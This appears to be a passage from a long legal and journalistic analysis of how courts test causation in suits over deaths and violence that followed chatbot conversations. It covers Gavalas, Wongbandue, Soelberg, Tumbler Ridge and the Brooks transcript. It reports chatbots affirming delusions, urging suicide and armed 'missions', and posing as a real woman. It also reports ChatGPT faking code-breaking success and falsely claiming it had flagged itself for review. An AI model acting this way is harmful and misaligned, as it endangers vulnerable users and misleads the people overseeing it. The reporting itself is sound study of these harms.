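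Wan raised the idea of a lower dose herself, so on this account ChatGPT mainly assisted her. The alleged advice about secrecy may matter more than the schedule, because if ChatGPT persuaded her not to tell anyone, it kept the plan from her doctor, the person most likely to interrupt it. Many patients want to stop a drug with unpleasant effects, and a doctor who knows can slow the reduction, try another drug or explain the danger.

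### How the law tests causation

In an American civil suit, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. The basic test is **but-for cause**, which means that the harm would not have happened without the conduct. If Adam Raine would have died that April in any case, ChatGPT was not a but-for cause of his death, however bad its replies were.

The but-for test gives an absurd result when two causes are each enough on their own. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause, and nobody would be liable. California, where families have filed most of their suits against OpenAI, uses a **substantial factor** test that covers such cases. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more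 than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause, so a family does not have to show that the chatbot was the main cause. Except in cases like the two fires, though, the family still faces the but-for test, because conduct does not count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

Earlier illness is not in itself a defense. Under a long-standing rule, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full injury, even if a sturdier person would have been unharmed. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's history is still relevant to whether he would have died anyway.

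Plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in cases where the user had no history of mental health problems. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, died in April 2026 after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), describe him as a healthy boy with no mental health problems and say that the chatbot led him "unprompted" into philosophical talk that convinced him life was suffering. They add that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is the clearest claim so far that a user's wish to die began with a chatbot. The full log could show whether he or the chatbot brought up the subject, though a teenager can hide earlier despair from his parents and the police.

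In medical cases, statistics can help with the but-for question. Suppose that some exposure multiplies the risk of a death by $R$. If it causes extra deaths and does not merely hasten deaths that were coming anyway, the share of deaths among exposed people that would not have happened without it is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

If the exposure doubles the risk, it causes half of those deaths, so a plaintiff relying on statistics alone needs $R$ above two. If it quadruples the risk, it causes three-quarters of them. The Straits Times gives Wan's cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills patients who take their medication. The American Academy of Neurology estimated in 2017 that it kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. Her parents would need evidence that stopping the drug raised her risk well above that rate. Doctors can study that question in other patients,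 but her parents would also need to show that she would not have stopped the drug without ChatGPT, and no comparable statistics exist for that.

Suicide raises a further problem because courts traditionally treated it as an **intervening act**, a free decision by the victim that breaks the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court allowed an exception where a defendant's negligence causes a mental illness that produces an uncontrollable impulse to die, but not where the person could still control the act. Courts have also made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have a duty to protect the people in their care. More generally, a later act is less likely to break the chain if it is the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. Families rely on this principle when they argue that a company whose system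 flags suicidal messages can foresee suicide.

These rules could affect the suicide cases differently. The delusion Madison's family describes makes it easier to argue that she was not choosing freely, but it also makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that an independent illness killed her. Adam Raine seems to have understood what he was doing, which helps OpenAI argue that he chose freely, but the replies his parents quote deal much more directly with suicide. Wan and Nelson did not mean to die, so in their cases no deliberate suicide comes between the advice and the death.

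California courts have also been reluctant to hold people liable for failing to talk someone out of suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counseled their son before he killed himself. The state's supreme court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no legal duty to refer him to professional help. A suit that treats a chatbot as a bad counselor could face the same objection.

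*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes the Raines' strict product liability claim. They argue that ChatGPT is defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove that the company was careless, but they still have to prove that the defect caused the death.

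### When one person's words cause another's death

American courts have already convicted a person of killing someone through words. In 2014 Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in Massachusetts after a long exchange of messages with Michelle Carter, 17, who had repeatedly urged him to go through with it. Roy had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before, so Carter's lawyers could argue that the wish to die was his own, much as OpenAI does about Adam Raine.

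In 2017, a judge sitting without a jury convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter. He found that Roy had broken the chain of causation when he stopped partway through the attempt, so he based the conviction on what Carter did next rather than on her months of messages. Over the phone, she told Roy to go back, and she did nothing to get help although she knew the danger he was in. The judge held that this conduct caused Roy's death. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction and rejected her free speech defense. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

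*Carter* establishes that, at least in Massachusetts, words from a distance can legally cause a suicide, even when the person was already suicidal. But the evidence may need to be very specific. In this case, Roy had changed his mind, and Carter's instruction reversed that decision within minutes. Nobody had recorded the call, so the finding depended heavily on a message Carter later sent to a friend describing what she had told him.

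In *Raine*, the nearest equivalent is the alleged reply about leaving something for the family to find. Adam was looking for a way to be stopped, and the reply discouraged it. But he lived for another two weeks, and many other things could have influenced him in that time. The chat log is better evidence of what was said than anything in *Carter*, but it is weaker evidence that the words decided the outcome.

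The comparison also has limits. Carter was a person who knew Roy was in danger, and the court convicted her for her own recklessness. A chatbot cannot stand trial, so the suits target choices a company made months earlier about training, safeguards and release. The lower burden of proof in a civil suit helps the families.

Other states draw the line elsewhere. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's supreme court ruled that Minnesota could punish him for *assisting* a suicide, but that its bans on *encouraging* or *advising* one violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Under that ruling, messages that strengthen a person's resolve would be treated differently from messages that give practical help, even if the encouragement did more to bring about the death. Because this was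 a criminal case, it does not decide what a family can recover from a company.

### Rulings and settlements so far

The most important ruling on a chatbot and a suicide came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to go forward, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

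Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the output as speech, which left the company free to raise the argument again. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes her as rejecting the First Amendment argument, but her ruling was narrower than that.

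Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because a company designs the chatbot's tendency to agree, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot says. The order did not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death.

A trial might have decided that, but in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the Garcia case. JURIST reports that court documents also showed agreements in other families' suits. A settlement establishes only that each side preferred its terms to the cost and risk of continuing, and federal evidence rules generally bar anyone from using one to prove that the defendant was liable. This settlement suggests that the companies saw some risk in a trial, which could have led to a large award, months of bad publicity and the release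 of internal documents. They would have had reason to avoid these outcomes even if they were confident about causation.

The settlement also ended the chance of an appeal in *Garcia* on whether chatbot output is speech. Other judges can consider Conway's order, but it does not bind them. In October 2026, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University was still arguing that question against OpenAI in another federal case, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

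*Raine* has moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused all of them until a trial judge was assigned. MLex describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits, but the motion that led to the order, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight of the cases and lists five deaths among them. The others include the suit by Allan Brooks, who is alive. Tech Justice Law expects its newest cases, including Habib's, to join the group. Florida and eight other states have brought their own suits, so Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

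In April 2026 a federal judge also refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI's objection concerned a parallel case in state court, so the ruling did not address what caused the deaths.

No publicly reported lawsuit over a chatbot-linked death had reached a verdict by early December 2026. The closest comparison is a social media case in which a California jury in March found Meta and Google negligent over the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used their apps compulsively since she was a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports an award of $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta responsible for 70%. The verdict shows that jurors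 can hold app makers responsible for harming a user's mental health. But the woman was alive, so the jury did not have to decide whether a suicide had broken the chain of causation.

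## Attacks, killings and journeys that followed chatbot conversations

In the suicides and medical cases, one person's decision was enough to cause the harm. An attack or a journey also depends on whether the target is there, whether the user can get in, and whether other people intervene. In five cases from 2025 and 2026, chatbot users acted on a belief or a plan in surroundings that the chatbot could neither see nor change.

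### Jonathan Gavalas and the truck near Miami airport

Gavalas, 36, lived in Jupiter, Florida, and ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. Most of what follows is alleged in his complaint, but some comes from chat transcripts that the *Wall Street Journal* reviewed. In *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, Jargon (2026) usually makes clear which is which. She reports that the father found the logs on his son's computer about two weeks after the death, and that they filled 2,000 printed pages.

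Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, travel plans and help with writing. On 12 August he switched on a voice mode that responds to the emotion in a user's speech, and told the chatbot it was "way too real". Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports that Gemini gained a memory of past conversations the next day, and that he soon upgraded to a $250-a-month subscription with a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), his family alleges that the chatbot then took on a persona he had not asked for and wrote as though it were influencing real events, such as the paths of asteroids. He named the chatbot Xia, and it called him its husband.

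He came to believe that Xia was a conscious being in captivity. In replies quoted in the complaint, Gemini wrote that federal agents were watching him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) quotes an exchange in which he sent a photo of an SUV's license plate. Gemini replied that it was running the plate, and then that the car belonged to the agents and they had followed him home. According to IBTimes UK, no such query took place. The conversation already resembled a spy story, and Gemini's replies to the photo continued it.

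On 29 September Gavalas, armed and wearing tactical gear, drove for more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami International Airport. According to his father, Gemini had told him that a truck would be carrying a humanoid robot that could serve as its body, and that he should intercept and destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. No truck came. According to Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, Gemini blamed government surveillance and called off the mission when Gavalas reported this. Gavalas then drove home.

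On 1 October he went back, this time for a medical mannequin that Gemini had told him was inside the building. The door code Gemini had given him didn't work, and the chatbot again declared the mission compromised and told him to withdraw.

He killed himself the next day. In the transcripts, Gemini had begun to present his death as the only way left for them to be together. He wrote repeatedly that he was afraid and that he worried about what his death would do to his family. A couple of Gemini's replies in the last conversation told him to seek help and gave him a hotline, but others that day urged him on.

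*Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Gavalas in its headline as having "resisted" the chatbot's call for a mass-casualty event. The word implies that he chose not to attack, but according to the complaint, he went to the site prepared to act and left because there was nothing there. "Luckily, no truck arrived," the family's lawyers wrote. Nobody can now establish what he would have done if an ordinary delivery truck had pulled in, which would not have been surprising at a storage facility near an airport's cargo hub.

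### Sending a man to a place the chatbot could not see

The companies and locations that Gemini gave Gavalas were real. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, argues that this strengthened the delusion, since a missing building might have made Gavalas realize something was wrong. But anyone can find the address of a storage facility, and Gemini had no means of carrying out the rest of the plan. It could not send a truck, put a mannequin in a room or set the code on a lock. It also could not check whether the truck was there, because its only information about the site was what Gavalas told it.

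As a result, the text led Gavalas to go armed to the same place twice in three days, and he accomplished nothing there. These two failures were the best evidence he ever had that the story was false. But a language model continues the conversation it is given, and in a spy story an empty rendezvous means that the enemy found out, so a single reply was enough to make each failure look like further proof of the conspiracy. According to Beck, Gavalas became more desperate to join Xia after the missions failed, and no less convinced that she existed.

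Of everything the chatbot allegedly told him to do that week, the suicide depended least on whether the story was true. Unlike the missions, it required no truck, code or cooperation from anyone else.

### Google's reply, and what else was going on

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google expresses sympathy, concedes that its models "are not perfect" and says that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google's representatives also told reporters that the conversations were fantasy role-play.

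The transcripts support part of this. Jargon reports that Gemini several times described itself as a language model engaged in fictional role-play, and at other times tried to end the conversation. After each reminder, the same story resumed. The complaint quotes an exchange from August in which Gavalas asked whether this was role-play. Gemini answered no and called his question a "classic dissociation response".

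Gavalas was not role-playing, although the software may well have been. He quit his job in late September, which astonished his father, and then drove to Miami with weapons. Chail, too, had read a plain statement that he was talking to a robot, and it made little difference. When a disclaimer appears only occasionally and the story continues afterward, it is easy to treat the disclaimer as part of the story.

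The family also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. Edelson has said it is unclear whether the most alarming conversations reached a human reviewer. If they didn't, the flags would show that software had detected something, but not that anyone at Google knew about it.

Google has asked the court to dismiss the suit. Beck reports that the company pointed out in its motion that when Gemini once tried to end the conversation for Gavalas's safety, he replied that it had misinterpreted him. In a later brief, summarized in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argued that words and ideas exchanged with a chatbot cannot be a "hazard" of the kind that supports an injury claim, and that the First Amendment also protects people who receive speech. Google has meanwhile redesigned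 the help feature that Gemini displays in a crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

If the complaint is accurate, the ideas Gavalas acted on originated in Gemini's messages. He had no known history of mental illness, and nothing in the published accounts suggests he was interested in trucks or robots before Gemini's messages mentioned them. He did have other serious troubles. His wife wanted a divorce, and he had pleaded not guilty to a domestic violence charge. County records show missed mortgage payments. Ten days before the first trip to Miami, police cited him for driving on an expired license. This breached the agreement under which prosecutors would have dropped the domestic violence charge, and he had to appear in court in October.

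Those troubles could help explain a breakdown, and why he was in despair that week, but they don't explain the robot. The full log might, but the *Miami Herald* notes that the suit does not provide the full transcripts or their context. In the published extracts, the claim that Gemini needs a body appears in Gemini's own messages, but the extracts do not show what Gavalas had written just before.

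### Thongbue Wongbandue's trip to New York

Thongbue Wongbandue also set out for an address that a chatbot had given him. He was 76, a former chef in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. On Facebook Messenger, he began chatting with "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created. Reuters obtained the messages from his family and published its account in August 2025. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and invited him to visit, giving him a street address in New York and a door code.

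On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and the police told the family they could not stop him. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

The record of the messages is unusually complete. Gavalas left 2,000 pages, but according to Reuters the whole romantic exchange between Wongbandue and Billie came to about a thousand words. Their conversation was therefore too short to have been a gradual spiral. Wongbandue may not have been clinically deluded. He was confused, and he believed a program that told him it was a woman who wanted to see him. Meta displayed a notice that the messages came from AI, but the messages themselves contradicted it.

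Among the five cases, the chatbot's role in starting the act is clearest here. Without it, there would have been no Billie and no invitation, and it is hard to think of another reason he would have left for New York that night. The chatbot's messages almost certainly caused the journey, which exposed a frail man to an ordinary danger. But no message called for his death, and he could have fallen on any errand after dark.

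Like Gemini, the chatbot had given its user a location where nobody was waiting. If Wongbandue had caught his train, he would not have found Billie there, and the trip might have ended in embarrassment and gone unreported. Meta declined to comment on the death.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Alex Taylor

Soelberg, 56, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, in Greenwich, Connecticut, where he killed her and then himself in August 2025. He had posted hours of video of his ChatGPT conversations online, so part of the log is public. He chose what to post, however, so the videos are selective, as are the excerpts that lawyers quote.

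The *Wall Street Journal* reviewed the videos soon after the deaths. ChatGPT had assured Soelberg that he was not crazy. When he wrote that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him, it replied that it believed him. When his mother got angry at him for switching off a printer they shared, the chatbot suggested that she was reacting like someone protecting a surveillance device.

Adams's heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, O'Brien reports. The printer exchange is good evidence that ChatGPT helped direct the delusions at Adams. Soelberg brought the suspicion, but the reply treated a household quarrel that could have meant nothing as incriminating. ChatGPT was no better placed to judge than Gemini was at the storage facility, because all its information about Adams came from a man who thought she was spying on him.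 A cousin or a doctor who heard the same story could have called her or looked at the printer.

That is strong evidence that the chatbot reinforced his belief, but the evidence that it contributed to the killing is much weaker. When the heirs sued in December 2025, the Associated Press reported that the public chats contained no specific discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself. The heirs alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full log. Soelberg's heavy drinking and mental-health crises also began years before he used ChatGPT. Most people who hold paranoid beliefs about a relative never attack anyone, so even proof that the chatbot reinforced his belief would not explain why he acted on it.

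Taylor, 35, lived with his father in Florida and had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had used ChatGPT for years without apparent trouble. In the spring of 2025, while writing a novel with its help, he became convinced that a conscious being called Juliet lived inside the software. In April he decided that OpenAI had killed her. The *New York Times* reported his story in June 2025, relying largely on his father, Kent Taylor.

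Taylor threatened revenge against OpenAI's executives, and in messages that *Rolling Stone* published, ChatGPT's replies encouraged him. He never got near the company, which is on the other side of the country. At home, he hit his father during an argument about the chatbot, and his father called the police and warned them that his son was mentally ill. While waiting for the police, Taylor told ChatGPT that he was going to die that day, and it replied with crisis resources. When the officers arrived, he ran at them with a weapon, and they shot and killed him.

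By then the chatbot was responding appropriately, with text that urged restraint. It could not contact the officers or persuade them to wait. His father had spoken to them directly, but he could not persuade them either.

The messages that journalists read are documented, while the account of Taylor's last weeks comes mostly from his father, Kent Taylor. Together they support the view that the chatbot reinforced his wish for revenge. The cause of his belief in Juliet is harder to determine. His illness can produce such beliefs on its own, but he also looked for her in the software, and it answered as if she were there. Kent Taylor had seen his son use the same product for years with no such result, which is some evidence that either the illness or the product had changed. That same April, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, but Taylor's belief in Juliet began earlier,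 so the update cannot have started it.

### Tumbler Ridge: assistance and a warning nobody gave

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

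Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT. The dispute is mainly about whether it gave her practical help and whether OpenAI should have told the police about her, and partly about whether it contributed to her state of mind.

Both sides agree on the main events. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's abuse-detection system flagged her account for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered alerting the police, decided against it and banned the account. She opened a second account and kept using the service. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in the spring of 2026 that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

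British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026. The province's central allegation, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, is that OpenAI's own reviewers recommended referring the shooter's account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that management overruled them. The province also contends that one phone call could have prevented the shooting, but no court has tested either claim.

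The failure-to-warn claim rests on a different counterfactual from the one in the other four cases. The province needs to show that a call to the police in June would have led them to act, and that their action would still have been effective the following February. It does not need to show that ChatGPT changed Van Rootselaar's mind, because OpenAI could be at fault for keeping quiet even if she was already set on an attack before she started typing. The chat logs can help show that the police would have acted, because they record how specific the danger looked to someone reading them at the time. Whether the effect would have lasted until February depends on what the police would have found and what powers they had.

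OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related suits by victims and their families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The argument is formally about where to hold the trial, but it also points to other institutions that might have stopped the shooter.

The evidence of assistance is so far mostly press reporting. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two *Mother Jones* articles reporting that ChatGPT responded warmly to the shooter's preparations and gave her practical advice. One of the articles relies on several unnamed sources. If the logs confirm these reports, ChatGPT's replies had an assisting role and possibly also a reinforcing one. How much the advice mattered would depend on whether she used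 it in the attack and how easily she could have found it elsewhere. It is not publicly known where the idea of an attack came from.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the chat logs released on 8 December with only narrow redactions. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American statute on stored communications, but she found these grounds insufficient. She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and that the press had already reported much of the content.

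The order leaves out the conversations about weapons for now, while the two sides work out a narrow proposal to keep them sealed. That is sensible, but the public will probably learn how ChatGPT answered a troubled teenager well before it learns how much practical help she got. The judge called how ChatGPT answered her a central issue in the suits. The ruling is about access to evidence, not what caused the shooting.

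In a second dispute over documents, this one in Canada, the Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order from the privacy commissioner in British Columbia's Supreme Court. The company has also promised better detection of banned users who return, and procedures for referring threats to the police.

ChatGPT had no view of the school in Tumbler Ridge, just as Gemini had none of the storage facility near Miami. But OpenAI's reviewers had read the messages and could have called someone. Some of them wanted to, if the province is right about what they recommended.

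### The five cases side by side

The entries for Gavalas rely only on his father's complaint, except where the transcripts confirm it. The entries for Tumbler Ridge may change once the logs are public.

| Case | Who had the idea first | What the text added | What the act achieved | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Gavalas | Gemini, by his father's account; the full log is not public | A destination, a reason to go, an excuse for each failure, and later encouragement to die, mixed with hotline referrals | Nothing at the storage facility; his own death three days after the first trip | No truck came and the door code failed; nothing stopped the suicide |
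| Thongbue Wongbandue | The chatbot, which claimed to be a woman and invited him | An address, a door code and assurances that "Billie" was real | Nothing; he died from an accidental fall on the way | The fall; his family and the police had not been able to keep him at home |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Soelberg had the suspicions; the origin of the plan to kill is unknown | Agreement, and sinister readings of his mother's behavior | His mother's death and his own | Nothing |
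| Alex Taylor | Unclear for the belief in Juliet; he made the threats | Replies in Juliet's name and approval of revenge, then crisis resources on the last day | Nothing against OpenAI; an assault on his father and his own death | Distance protected the executives; police shot him |
| Tumbler Ridge | Unknown | Practical advice and approval, according to press reports | Eight deaths, besides the attacker's own, and 27 people injured | Nothing in time; OpenAI banned one account but did not call the police |

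## Delusions that grew over weeks of conversation, and what the chat logs contain

Unlike most of the users described so far, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks survived and described their beliefs to reporters. Neither had a reported history of psychosis. Brooks also gave the reporters his whole transcript, which shows how his belief developed from the opening question until he gave it up.

### Eugene Torres and the false universe

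Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, began using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), which reprints the opening of a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill, reports that his use changed in May 2025, when he brought up simulation theory. This is the idea that people live in a digital copy of the world controlled by a powerful computer or an advanced society.

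In *AI*, forum user DB2 quotes ChatGPT's reply, which described the feeling that reality is "scripted or staged" as an intuition many people share. In another reply, quoted by Longreads (2025), ChatGPT told Torres that the world existed to contain him, that it had failed to do so, and that he was waking up. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) reports that the chatbot also called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake them from within.

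A man who believes he has a mission to break out of a simulated world has a reason to drop whatever ties him to it, which simulation theory alone does not give him. Ha reports that ChatGPT encouraged Torres to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his family and friends, and that he did. When Torres asked whether complete belief would let him survive something that would kill anyone else, ChatGPT answered that it would. He did not try it, but he later said that the chatbot had almost killed him.

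Eventually Torres accused ChatGPT of lying. It replied that it had lied, that it had done the same thing to 12 other people, and that it now wanted to reform. It told him to contact the media, which is how his story reached the *Times*. ChatGPT had no access to other people's conversations, so it probably invented the 12 victims, as it had the Breakers. The confession gave Torres a new role as the person exposing ChatGPT, and he again followed its suggestion.

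Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected that Hill had shown ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but had presented "zero evidence" that it caused them. He has a point about the belief, because Torres raised simulation theory himself and must already have been taking the pills and ketamine that ChatGPT suggested changing. His objection is weaker for Torres's acts. The *Times* reported that the advice about drugs and family came from ChatGPT, and believing in simulation theory doesn't require either. Torres's messages from just before that advice would show whether he had been asking for permission.

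The drug changes also make the cause harder to determine. Ketamine can make the world feel unreal, and suddenly stopping some sleeping pills or anti-anxiety drugs can cause insomnia and agitation. Torres's beliefs may have been partly caused by the drug changes, as bromide partly caused those of the man who replaced his salt with it, though the conversation would still have led Torres to make those changes.

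### Allan Brooks and the mathematical discovery

Brooks, 47, was a corporate recruiter and divorced father of three in Cobourg, Ontario. For a couple of years he had used ChatGPT for recipes, emails and advice during his divorce. On 6 May 2025 his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number.

*Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of the *Times*' analysis of the transcript, reports that Brooks then said current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought this was where ChatGPT's replies turned from straightforward and mostly accurate to flattering. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, counts only 36 messages between the question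 about pi and a reply telling Brooks that he had "pierced the veil".

Around midnight, Brooks asked if he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. He also sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic too. One of them, Louis, told him he might be onto something.

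Over the next few days ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", for the idea that numbers change over time, and proposed uses for it. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after a butler he had long joked about hiring. One proposed use was breaking codes. ChatGPT began by writing real programs for this, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had no training in computer science and could not tell that the reported success was false.

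The false result implied that Brooks could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and ChatGPT told him to warn them. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. He also phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down his message. ChatGPT drafted the warnings and suggested a new job title for his LinkedIn profile so that people would take him seriously.

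Of the people Brooks contacted, only a mathematician at an American federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told him that the others had not answered because the findings were too serious. On 17 May it wrote that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and Brooks began checking the street through his curtains. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on the conversation, eating little and sleeping badly.

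Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in three weeks, and it reassured him each time. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. It replied that it was not and that he was "deep in the woods of something real". When his brother warned him that he seemed manic, ChatGPT wrote a long reply with a section on why he did not have delusions of grandeur, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the theory for his brother. Like Gemini's replies to Gavalas after the truck failed to appear, these answers made each piece of contrary evidence part of the story.

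Brooks stopped believing in his theory on 24 May. It bothered him that nobody had answered his latest messages, about a signal from aliens. He described the theory to Gemini as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance it was real was near zero. For half an hour he copied each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT wrote that it had made everything up.

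The originating role is easier to assign here than in most cases. Brooks made a vague remark about dimensions, and ChatGPT introduced the name, the code-breaking, the danger and the instruction to warn the authorities. ChatGPT then assisted him by drafting the messages. Gemini had a restraining role, but only at the end.

### What readers of the transcript found

Brooks wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The *Times* reporters read hundreds of pages of the conversation, used AI systems to search and summarize the rest, and sent parts to experts.

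To test whether other chatbots would have behaved better, they also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, all three affirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat. *DelusionEval* later ran this kind of replay test with more users and newer models.

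The *Times* concluded that Gemini broke Brooks's delusion because it saw the whole fantastic story at once, without the long build-up. That seems incomplete, because Milton describes an earlier check in which Gemini had not seen the build-up either. It replied that if the theory were viable, Brooks would have a mind almost without precedent in human history. The reply was defensible because of the "if", but Brooks took comfort from it. He later realized that his first questions had been leading, and he made the second set neutral. A chatbot's second opinion may therefore depend on whether the user is ready to ask for an unwelcome answer.

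Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the whole transcript. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that Adler found an exchange in the last part in which Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself. It replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Adler had been unsure enough to ask the company even though he knew how the systems worked, and Brooks had much less knowledge with which to judge the claims. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, whose answers, according to Adler, were mostly generic, with advice on personalization settings.

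Adler also ran classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had developed and published with MIT. Futurism reports that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. These percentages come from one conversation of just over 200 messages. They show that software could detect the pattern, but not how many harmless conversations the same software would flag. Milton therefore goes too far in concluding that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent the spiral.

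Clinicians have assessed Brooks differently. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of the chat and, from the text alone, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his cannabis use was significant, because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July, when he no longer held the belief, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

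The ending supports the therapist's view, because Brooks looked for contrary evidence and gave up the belief within an hour or so of getting it from a source he trusted. For most of the three weeks, his situation was closer to that of a man whose expert adviser was lying to him. Still, he may have had a history of mental illness that was left out of the news story, and lack of sleep can bring on mania in someone prone to it.

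Torres's and Brooks's conversations both took place after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, so withdrawing it did not end the problem. OpenAI had also recently added a memory feature that carried details from one chat into the next, which meant a new chat no longer gave the user a fresh start. The *Times* noted that reports of delusional chats increased around the time this feature arrived. That is weak evidence by itself, since the number of users and press attention were also growing.

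### Nineteen chat logs

Moore and colleagues compared the logs of 19 people to see which features recur. They advertised a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, asking for volunteers who could describe how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. They got other logs through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details first. Journalists had already confirmed the real-life events described in some participants' logs.

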